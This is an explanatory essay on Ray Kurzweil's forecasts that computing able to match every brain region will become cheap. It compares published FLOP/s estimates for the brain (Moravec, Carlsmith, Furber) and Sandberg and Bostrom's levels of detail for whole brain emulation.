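# Simulating every region of the human brain cheaply: how much computing it needs, and whether researchers expect brain emulation

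## What exactly is claimed about simulating the brain cheaply?

A brain simulation is a computer model of all or part of a brain that researchers run to see how it behaves. Neuroscientists use these models to study how circuits of nerve cells give rise to perception, memory and decisions, and some clinicians would like to test treatments on them before treating patients. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who works at Google, has argued for more than twenty years that enough computing power to reproduce every region of the human brain will soon cost about $1,000.

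The claim is hard to assess in that short form because it doesn't specify how closely the computer would have to follow the brain, what a model of a "region" has to do to count, or who would supply the program. Kurzweil has also worded it differently at different times. The wording matters because a machine that can do what a brain does, a model with as many cells as a brain, and a copy of one person's brain may need very different amounts of computing, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

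### Neurons, synapses and calculations per second

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A neuron adds up the signals it receives and, when the total passes a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. *CS123, Intro to AI*, a set of course notes, gives each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synaptic connections and a firing rate of 0.1 to 200 spikes a second. Multiplying neurons by connections gives 86 trillion to 860 trillion synapses. The usual round number is about 100 trillion, which Kurzweil also gives in *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s. The essay *Brain limits* starts from a quadrillion, ten times as many. An estimate of computing based on the number of synapses is therefore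 uncertain by a factor of ten, in addition to any uncertainty about what each synapse computes.

Kurzweil estimates that the brain's electrochemical signalling is ten million times slower than electronics, and that the brain makes up for this by using all its connections at the same time. To keep pace, a computer must do as much work each second as all those connections combined, so the argument depends on the computer's speed.

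Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One such operation might be adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. Kurzweil uses the vaguer "calculations per second". *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a personal blog post reviewing his latest book, calls a calculation "a pretty slippery item". The reviewer spent much of a career making programs run faster. On the mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s, one instruction might take one tick of the machine's clock and another six, so instructions per second were a poor measure of the work done. Counting floating-point operations fixes part of this problem, but it leaves out a machine's memory capacity and how quickly data move around inside it, which both matter for a model with trillions of synapses. Still, treating "calculations per second" and FLOP/s as the same does little harm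 to estimates that are only good to a factor of ten or so.

These numbers are usually written as powers of ten. 10¹⁶ is a one followed by sixteen zeros, or ten quadrillion. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10¹⁶ is a hundred times 10¹⁴. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), puts the DEC PDP-1, a 1959 computer, at about 10⁵ operations per second. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer ran at about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005.

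### How Kurzweil's wording has changed

In the talk from the early 2000s, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs "20 million billion calculations per second", or 2 × 10¹⁶, and expected that much computing power to cost a thousand dollars in about twenty years. In 2002 he predicted that this would happen in 2019.

By August 2005 Kurzweil had halved his earlier figure. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he said that ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations per second would provide "a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain", and would be available for $1,000 by around 2020. Blue Gene/L then ran at a hundredth of that speed. He added that the controversy was now about the algorithms, and that it was reasonable to expect effective models for most of the brain within two decades, or by about 2025.

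He put it more strongly in an interview with Computerworld soon after his book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. He called it a conservative expectation that "a very accurate detailed simulation of all the regions of the brain" would exist by the late 2020s. He also said that 10¹⁶ calculations per second was "sufficient to emulate all the regions of the brain", and that two planned Japanese supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010.

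So one interview uses the number for a functional equivalent and the other uses it for an emulation, and neither explains why it should cover both. A functional equivalent of a region only has to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, by whatever method takes the least computing. Kurzweil seems to have had something like this in mind in the earlier talk, where he described models of several dozen brain regions that recreate each region's methods in ordinary software and closely match its results. But readers who see the words "accurate", "detailed" and "emulate" will reasonably picture a model that simulates the cells.

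In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges conversing by text try to tell a machine from a person. He also still dates the "Singularity", the merging of human and machine intelligence, to around 2045. He adds that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. The reviewer in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* found that his expectations had hardly changed in twenty years.

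Kurzweil seems to have lowered his figure for the brain to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. This comes second-hand from a blog review, *Will our children become cyborgs?*, and deserves some caution. The review also reports his view that if 10¹⁴ proves too little, there will soon afterwards be enough computing to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

Arithmetic supports part of that reply. Kurzweil estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or about nine years. The blog's reviewer, reading the trend off the book's own chart, gets a doubling every 18.4 months, which extends the nine years to ten. If the trend holds, finding that Kurzweil's estimate is a hundred times too low would delay his forecast by about a decade without refuting it. The forecast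 is therefore fairly robust to errors in the estimate, but only if they stay within a few powers of ten. How much simulating proteins would change the requirement is a separate question, and the reply's "soon" depends heavily on the answer.

Brain modelling also plays a smaller part in the forecast than it once did. In 2005 Kurzweil told Forbes that understanding the principles of human intelligence requires reverse-engineering the brain. In 2024 he credits recent advances in AI to artificial neural networks with many layers, which became practical once hardware was cheap enough to train them. He describes these networks as at least roughly modelled on mammalian brains, but reaching human-level AI this way does not require simulating a brain. Kurzweil still forecasts copying a particular brain, but as a later step. *New Book*, a post about his 2024 book, reports that he expects the upload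 of an entire brain in the early 2040s.

### Simulation, emulation and the diary

In its broad sense, "simulation" covers any running model of a brain or part of one, whatever its fidelity. Whole brain emulation is much narrower. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it as a computational model that matches a brain's "internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail". An emulation has to produce the right outputs for the same underlying reasons as the original. The report takes the distinction between emulation and simulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. When it contrasts the two terms, it uses "simulation" in a narrower sense, for a model that matches the brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal workings.

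Their illustration is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly and does well on anything close to what the diary covers. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's brain, so no amount of computing power can recover the missing part from the text alone.

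"At a chosen level of detail" is an important phrase in the definition, because the choice drives the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions:

- how accurate the wiring is
- what share of the neurons the model includes
- how many types of cell it distinguishes
- whether connections change with experience
- how finely it represents each neuron
- whether it includes neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits behave
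- how short its time steps are

Brain models represent neurons in varying detail, from units with no spikes, through neurons treated as single points, to neurons divided into compartments. One definition of a "whole brain" model requires at least 90% of the neurons in the real brain. Hardware estimates do not settle whether an emulation would be conscious, a question Kurzweil calls "not scientifically resolvable".

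The phrase "all the regions of the brain" fits awkwardly into this scheme. A region-level model treats each brain region as one unit with an average level of activity and contains no individual neurons, so it could literally include every region without coming close to an emulation. Kurzweil's functional equivalents are different from both, since they have to do each region's job but need not resemble its anatomy.

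Kurzweil gave separate estimates for modelling a brain in general and for copying a particular person's. In *The Singularity Is Near* he allowed 10¹⁶ calculations per second and 10¹³ bits of memory (a little over a terabyte) for a general model. For uploading, which means transferring a specific person's brain with every mental process intact, he suggested perhaps 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 10¹⁸ bits, a thousand times the computing and a hundred thousand times the memory. On his price trend, the computing for uploading would take another thirteen to fifteen years to become as cheap as the computing for a general model.

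Kurzweil has also denied that copying the brain is the plan for building AI. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on such forecasts, the philosopher David Chalmers raised whole brain emulation. Kurzweil answered that nobody claims that emulating the brain simply is AI, and that the engineering will let us understand intelligence (The New Atlantis, 2009). The magazine's correspondent doubted that replicating something at a very low level would let us understand its higher-level structure.

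The exchange involves two strategies. One is to work out the principles by which each region operates and rebuild the regions efficiently, which might need only modest computing but requires a great deal of understanding. The other is to copy the brain in enough detail that nobody has to understand the whole, which requires more data and computing power instead. The popular version of the claim tends to combine the first strategy's modest hardware estimate with the second's freedom from having to understand the brain, a combination that needs further argument.

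### Four premises

The claim rests on four premises: a stated amount of computing is enough, that amount will be cheap by a stated date, the software and data will become available, and informed researchers agree. Any one of these could be true while the rest are false.

How much computing is enough depends on what the simulation has to achieve, so a test of this premise has to specify that goal first. Kurzweil's own figures run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a 100,000-fold range, depending on the year and on whether he means reproducing the brain's abilities or a particular person's brain.

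The premise about price is the easiest to check because doing so requires no knowledge of neuroscience. Kurzweil predicted how much computing speed a specific sum of money would buy by a specific year. That year has passed, so readers can compare his forecast with current hardware prices.

Kurzweil is more careful about software and data than the short form of the claim suggests. In a passage of his 2005 book quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he writes that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and that understanding how the brain organises its resources is "even more critical". As AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his case, he expects this understanding to arrive because scanning tools double their resolution every year, databases of scans and models double in size about as fast, and researchers quickly turn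 new data into working models. The group objects that Kurzweil never measures this progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware, so the argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. The argument also depends on how quickly researchers can turn scanning data into understanding, since twice as much data is not the same as twice as much understanding.

In the early 2000s, Kurzweil said that "a lot of observers" accepted the hardware forecast, but in the same passage he called the software "more controversial". His claim of wide agreement therefore covered only hardware, and it doesn't show that neuroscientists expect anyone to emulate a human brain. In 2024 he also cited the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which by May 2022 matched his own date of 2029. But those forecasters were predicting when AI would reach human level, and a person can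 expect that by 2029 while thinking that brain emulation is a century away or will never happen.

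## How much computing would match what the brain does?

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates of the computing needed to replicate the human brain's relevant activities. The estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. AI Impacts warns that some of them don't look credible even on the surface, and it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

The collection also mixes two kinds of estimate. Some researchers, including Sandberg and Bostrom, estimate the computing needed to copy the brain's cells, and their figures rise steeply with the level of detail. Others make functional estimates, which are of the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ was for a "functional equivalent" of the brain's regions, so the fair comparison is with functional estimates.

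### Counting the signals

The most common approach is to count how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and then decide how many operations each arrival is worth. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, quotes the version in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Kurzweil assumed 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and let every connection perform 200 calculations per second:

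10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replaced the 200 with an equivalent "reset time" of five milliseconds and rounded the answer to 10¹⁶. But a reset time limits a connection's maximum speed, not its average speed, so his estimate in effect assumes that every neuron in the brain fires at top speed all the time.

Real neurons fire much less often than Kurzweil's rate of 200 spikes per second. Recordings from live animals usually find between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even those rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated how much energy each spike uses in the human cortex. He concluded that an average of 1.8 spikes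 per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and estimated the actual average at 0.16. Carlsmith gives this kind of evidence the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which is 200 to 2,000 times lower than Kurzweil's rate.

The number of synapses could instead raise the estimate, since Kurzweil used 10¹⁴ and most estimates fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The result also depends on how many computer instructions are needed to process each signal. In *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004), the computer engineer Steve Furber made the same kind of count with 10,000 inputs per neuron and arrived at about 10¹⁶ signals per second. He assumed ten instructions for each signal, which gives 10¹⁷ instructions per second, but wrote that the processing requirement "can only be guessed".

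| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Operations per spike | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The same with a rate of 1 | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Furber | 10¹⁵ | about 10 | 10 | 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

Kurzweil's total falls within Carlsmith's range even though the firing rate he assumed looks far too high. He combined that rate with the lowest plausible number of synapses and the lowest plausible amount of computing per signal, so the errors partly cancel.

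Carlsmith lists nine published estimates that use this basic approach, with results from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, and hardly at all in their assumptions about what a signal does. Agreement between them therefore doesn't confirm the approach, because if it is wrong, all nine estimates are wrong.

### Scaling up from a part that software can already replace

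Hans Moravec, a roboticist, based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, instead of counting synapses. He chose the retina because he thought he knew what it did. On his account it detects edges and motion, and his experience with robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 calculations for each detection. The retina sends its results to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and people can tell separate images apart only up to about ten per second. Matching the retina would therefore take 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or 10⁹ calculations per second. Moravec scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

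Both steps in Moravec's estimate are open to question. His figure of 10⁹ for the retina omits some of what the retina does. It also anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to a huge range of light levels and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. As for the scaling, Carlsmith (2020) finds in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report, that the brain is from a thousand to a million times "bigger" than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The choice of measure alone turns Moravec's single figure into a range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

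More recent models of the retina make the answer much less certain. Artificial neural networks trained to predict how the retina's output cells will fire do better on natural images than various older models. Carlsmith estimates that covering the whole retina with these networks would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the whole brain, Carlsmith's estimate becomes 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He is very unsure of these numbers, and nobody has shown that doing what the retina does requires networks this large. Still, whole-brain estimates based on the retina now differ by a factor of up to 100 million.

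The retina is also a doubtful stand-in for the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought. Signals in the retina travel almost entirely in one direction. The retina also changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, and it has a narrower job. It makes a good test case because experimenters can control what goes in and measure what comes out, and they can do neither for most circuits deeper in the brain. But those circuits may differ from the retina in ways that affect how much computing they need.

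Kurzweil used the same method with other parts of the brain. In 2005 he took Lloyd Watts's software, which reproduced how the auditory system locates sounds, and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He also used a University of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, and multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gave 10¹⁵. In a 2012 book he estimated that a "pattern recognizer", his proposed basic unit of the neocortex, needs 3,000 calculations per cycle and runs 100 cycles a second. From this he again arrived at 10¹⁴, the figure a reviewer attributed to him in 2024.

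All three estimates are below his well-known figure of 10¹⁶, so that figure was cautious by the standard of his own functional estimates. The cerebellar estimate differs from the other two because it comes from a simulation of neurons, which shows how much computing that particular simulation used. It counts as a functional estimate only if the simulated circuit did the real circuit's job, and scaling it by neuron count assumes that a cerebellar neuron needs about as much computing as any other.

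### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted it for its forecasts of AI and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts. He asked whether the brain gives us evidence that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, and he tried four ways of answering.

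| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells, with simple models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image recognition and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | Energy cost of erasing information | ceilings from 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
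| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Ratios measured in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds more of the biology to the signal count. Its central idea is that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can ignore everything else in the cell. Carlsmith separately estimates the computing needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other signals the brain uses.

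Learning is one of the least well-supported parts of the estimate, since neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computing needed to run them, and simple rules that strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides are active take perhaps three to five operations per update. From this, Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 operations per spike would be enough for learning. He expects the remaining signals to need little computing because most of them are slow, rare or diffuse. Neuropeptides, for example, are signalling molecules that drift through the space between cells and act on whole populations of them, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet. He admits that he is partly deferring to neuroscientists' habit of treating these signals as secondary, and that the habit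 could come from the limits of their instruments.

For the visual cortex, he starts with a network called EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using about 10⁹ operations per image. At ten images a second, that is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. It is harder to decide what share of the brain does the same job, and how much better the network would have to become to match a person. In his middle case, the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and full human performance takes 100 times more computing than the network uses. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He rightly calls these inputs "very made-up". He concludes only that it would take rather extreme assumptions to push the answer far above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the mechanistic range probably isn't much too low.

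The limit method starts from Landauer's principle in physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 10²¹ if each operation handled 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ if it used today's designs for multiplying circuits. These would be firm limits if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic, but it may not, and in theory a system can do very complicated computations while erasing few bits. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computing than these limits allow, partly because several of the experts were confident that it doesn't.

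Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and did not check the estimates. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, compared how quickly information moves within the brain and within a V100, a graphics chip then priced at around $10,000. The brain did no better than the chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts reached a much higher figure by treating each spike through a synapse as one step along a network and using a standard test of how many such steps supercomputers can take. Eight supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This method again counts the brain's signals, but assigns each one more than 500 operations because of how engineers balance computing and communication in supercomputers. AI Impacts has not investigated whether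 brains have a similar ratio.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. These estimates allow a probability of up to almost one half that the requirement lies between those two numbers, which differ by a factor of a million. He also says that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards lower requirements.

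Researchers disagree partly because they place the burden of proof differently. Some neuroscientists start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is needed. Others start from the complexity of the living cell and want proof that a given simplification loses nothing. There is too little evidence to satisfy either group, so their conclusions depend heavily on where they start.

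### Is one spike worth one operation?

The argument for counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse is simple. The spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that by adding one number to another. One study found that the strength of each synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

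Real synapses, however, release their chemicals only some of the time, and the effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over many milliseconds instead of arriving all at once. Modelling that rise and fall may matter, because a neuron can respond differently to spikes that arrive together. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, allowed 40 operations per spike to model it. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 more than covers this. Two experts he consulted thought modellers could summarise the effect with little computing or leave it out.

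A bigger risk is counting synapse computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, so even one operation per update brings the total to the top of Carlsmith's range or beyond it. Zanichelli and colleagues count updates at every time step in their estimate for human brain emulation, which helps explain why they conclude that it would need a large computing cluster. For a functional estimate, counting only when spikes arrive seems right, because a synapse whose strength isn't changing needs no computation between spikes.

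### Do dendrites raise the cost?

The signal count treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, but most inputs arrive on dendrites, the branches that carry signals to the cell body. Inputs on the same branch can amplify or weaken one another, and a branch can produce its own spikes. In one set of recordings from live rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

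In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of cortical cell and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from how those receptors behave.

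Carlsmith calculates that the larger network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. The table lists it alongside simpler models of a neuron.

| Stand-in for one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a simple spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, one compartment | 1,200 per millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
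| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 20 million per millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar total in 2015 by a different method. His estimate of 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s allowed for computation in dendrites and other mechanisms. If either figure is right, Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is at least 100,000 times too low.

There are good reasons to doubt that matching a neuron takes as much computing as the network uses. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the network's size as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one could do the job. They were also predicting precise spike times and voltages in a computer model of a neuron, and the brain may not depend on that precision. Carlsmith adds that needing a system to predict something doesn't mean that the thing can do whatever the system can. Meteorologists may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for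 example, but nobody could use the hurricane as a supercomputer. As a partial test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, offered a more general reply based on the shape of dendrites. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A point model adds them up, at one operation each, and applies one non-linear step, at ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If the model instead divides the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, and combines the results at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, branching can multiply the number of operations by about 11 at most.

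Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument, which assumes that the model already processes every input at every time step. His own budget counts operations only when a spike arrives. If each input spikes once per second, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond. If 100 branches each need a non-linear step every millisecond, those steps take far more computing than the single addition that the spike requires, and the total could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

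Even so, accounting for dendrites raises the estimate by a limited amount. A hundred branches at ten operations each, updated every millisecond in 10¹¹ neurons, come to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. A thousand branches would bring it to 10¹⁸. To reach 10²¹, each branch would have to do something much more elaborate than the tree argument allows. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a handful of branches would be enough, though at least one was unconvinced by this line of reasoning altogether. Dendrites therefore give good reason to doubt 10¹⁵ as a precise figure, but less reason to replace it with 10²¹.

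Counting small parts can also easily overstate how much computing a machine does. Carlsmith gives the example of neuroscientists who find a V100 chip and don't know how it works. If they counted one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at each of its billion clock ticks per second, they would credit it with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so their estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000. Estimates for the brain may be too high for the same reason. In local networks of thousands of neurons, for instance, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, perhaps because many unreliable cells together represent one quantity. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower requirements stronger than those for higher ones.

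### How later work uses the estimate

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have used Carlsmith's estimate more than they have tested it. Two that start from it, and so don't independently support it, are *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The first adopts his figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE* raises it by a factor of 10 to 100, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient and AI systems would need more computing for the hardest tasks. The result is equivalent to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a hundredfold in each direction.

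*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten, as a unit of comparison, because how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher estimates, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one calculation and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first calculation assumes a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, derived from the shortest possible pause between spikes. Kurzweil also used a maximum rate instead of an average, but this one is five to ten times higher than his, and the energy evidence counts against it as strongly as it does against his.

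### What a figure like 10¹⁵ means

A computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match what the brain does, though a cleverer method might need much less. Carlsmith compares his project to asking whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you would not have found the smallest number that could work. It would also make little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains.

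Kurzweil's first premise holds up fairly well. His figure of 10¹⁶ is ten times Carlsmith's best guess and well inside the mechanistic range, so it is a reasonable estimate for hardware that could match the brain's abilities. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about dendrites and learning, and it could still change the answer by several powers of ten.

The budget assumes that the right program already exists and that the memory is large enough and fast enough to access to keep the processors busy. Finding the program may take far more computing than running it. For example, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

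The figure also isn't an estimate of the computing needed to copy a brain. Carlsmith defines a task purely by its inputs and outputs, and explicitly leaves out consciousness and continuity with a particular person. The computing a copy would need depends on how much of the cell's machinery it has to reproduce.

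## How much computing and memory would a neuron-by-neuron copy need?

The figures people usually quote for copying a human brain come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a May 2007 workshop hosted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where both worked. Sandberg and Bostrom examined what it would take to scan a particular brain, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves like the original. They call the roadmap a first draft. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still quoted the roadmap's range of estimates to show how uncertain the hardware requirement is.

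To copy a brain without first understanding it, researchers would need a complete list of its parts at some scale, a record of how the parts connect, and rules for how each part changes over time. The amount of computing needed depends on how small the parts have to be.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sort the possible models into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala presented at the workshop. Each level from the spiking network down keeps what the level above it has and adds smaller parts. The table's totals are for simulating a human brain in real time. The table omits the top level (AI programs with no anatomy) and the bottom one (quantum effects) because the roadmap has no totals for them.

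| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them | no estimate | 30 megabytes |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes |
| 4. Spiking network | Every neuron, its spikes and its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion channels and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
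| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 exabytes |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of groups of bound proteins | 10²⁷ | 100 exabytes |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those groups sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 1,000 exabytes |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁸ exabytes |

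(A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and an exabyte is a thousand petabytes.)

The most literal reading of "all the regions of the brain" is level 2. A map of 100,000 regions and ten million connections would take about 30 megabytes, which any phone can hold. Sandberg and Bostrom list the computing cost as a question mark, presumably because it depends on what each region's program has to do. Less detailed models need less data and computing but require far more understanding of the brain. At the most detailed level, the rules are basic physics, but they have to be applied to 10²⁵ molecules.

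Simulating a body and surroundings for the emulated brain would add very little to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a body with realistic muscles, and several times that for convincing sights, sounds and touch.

The scheme is useful only if there is some level of detail below which a model can replace everything with simple rules. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, physicists can predict how a laser beam grows without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small eddies keep changing the large ones. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, if a short formula can replace the chemistry there. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level.

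In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that a level somewhere from 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala said level 4 was the least that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, but that capturing everything ion channels and chemical messengers contribute would probably take level 6 or lower. Others set the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

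This is thin evidence, because the acknowledgements name thirteen participants, all interested enough in brain emulation to attend a workshop on it, and their consensus covers a ten-million-fold range of computing. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question as strictly empirical and still open. An online summary of their survey, *Research Report*, sets minimum requirements for calling something an emulation: nearly every neuron, an accurate map of the synapses, different cell types, and activity on the time scale of spikes. These requirements correspond roughly to level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest finding out what is necessary by building a reference model in as much detail as possible, then removing details until its behaviour noticeably changes.

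### Checking the three totals

Each total in the roadmap is a product of three numbers: how many parts the model has, how many operations one update of a part takes, and how many updates the model makes per second. For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom use 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations and 1,000 updates per second:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Their table has 10¹⁸. Either they made a slip or they had 10¹⁴ synapses in mind.

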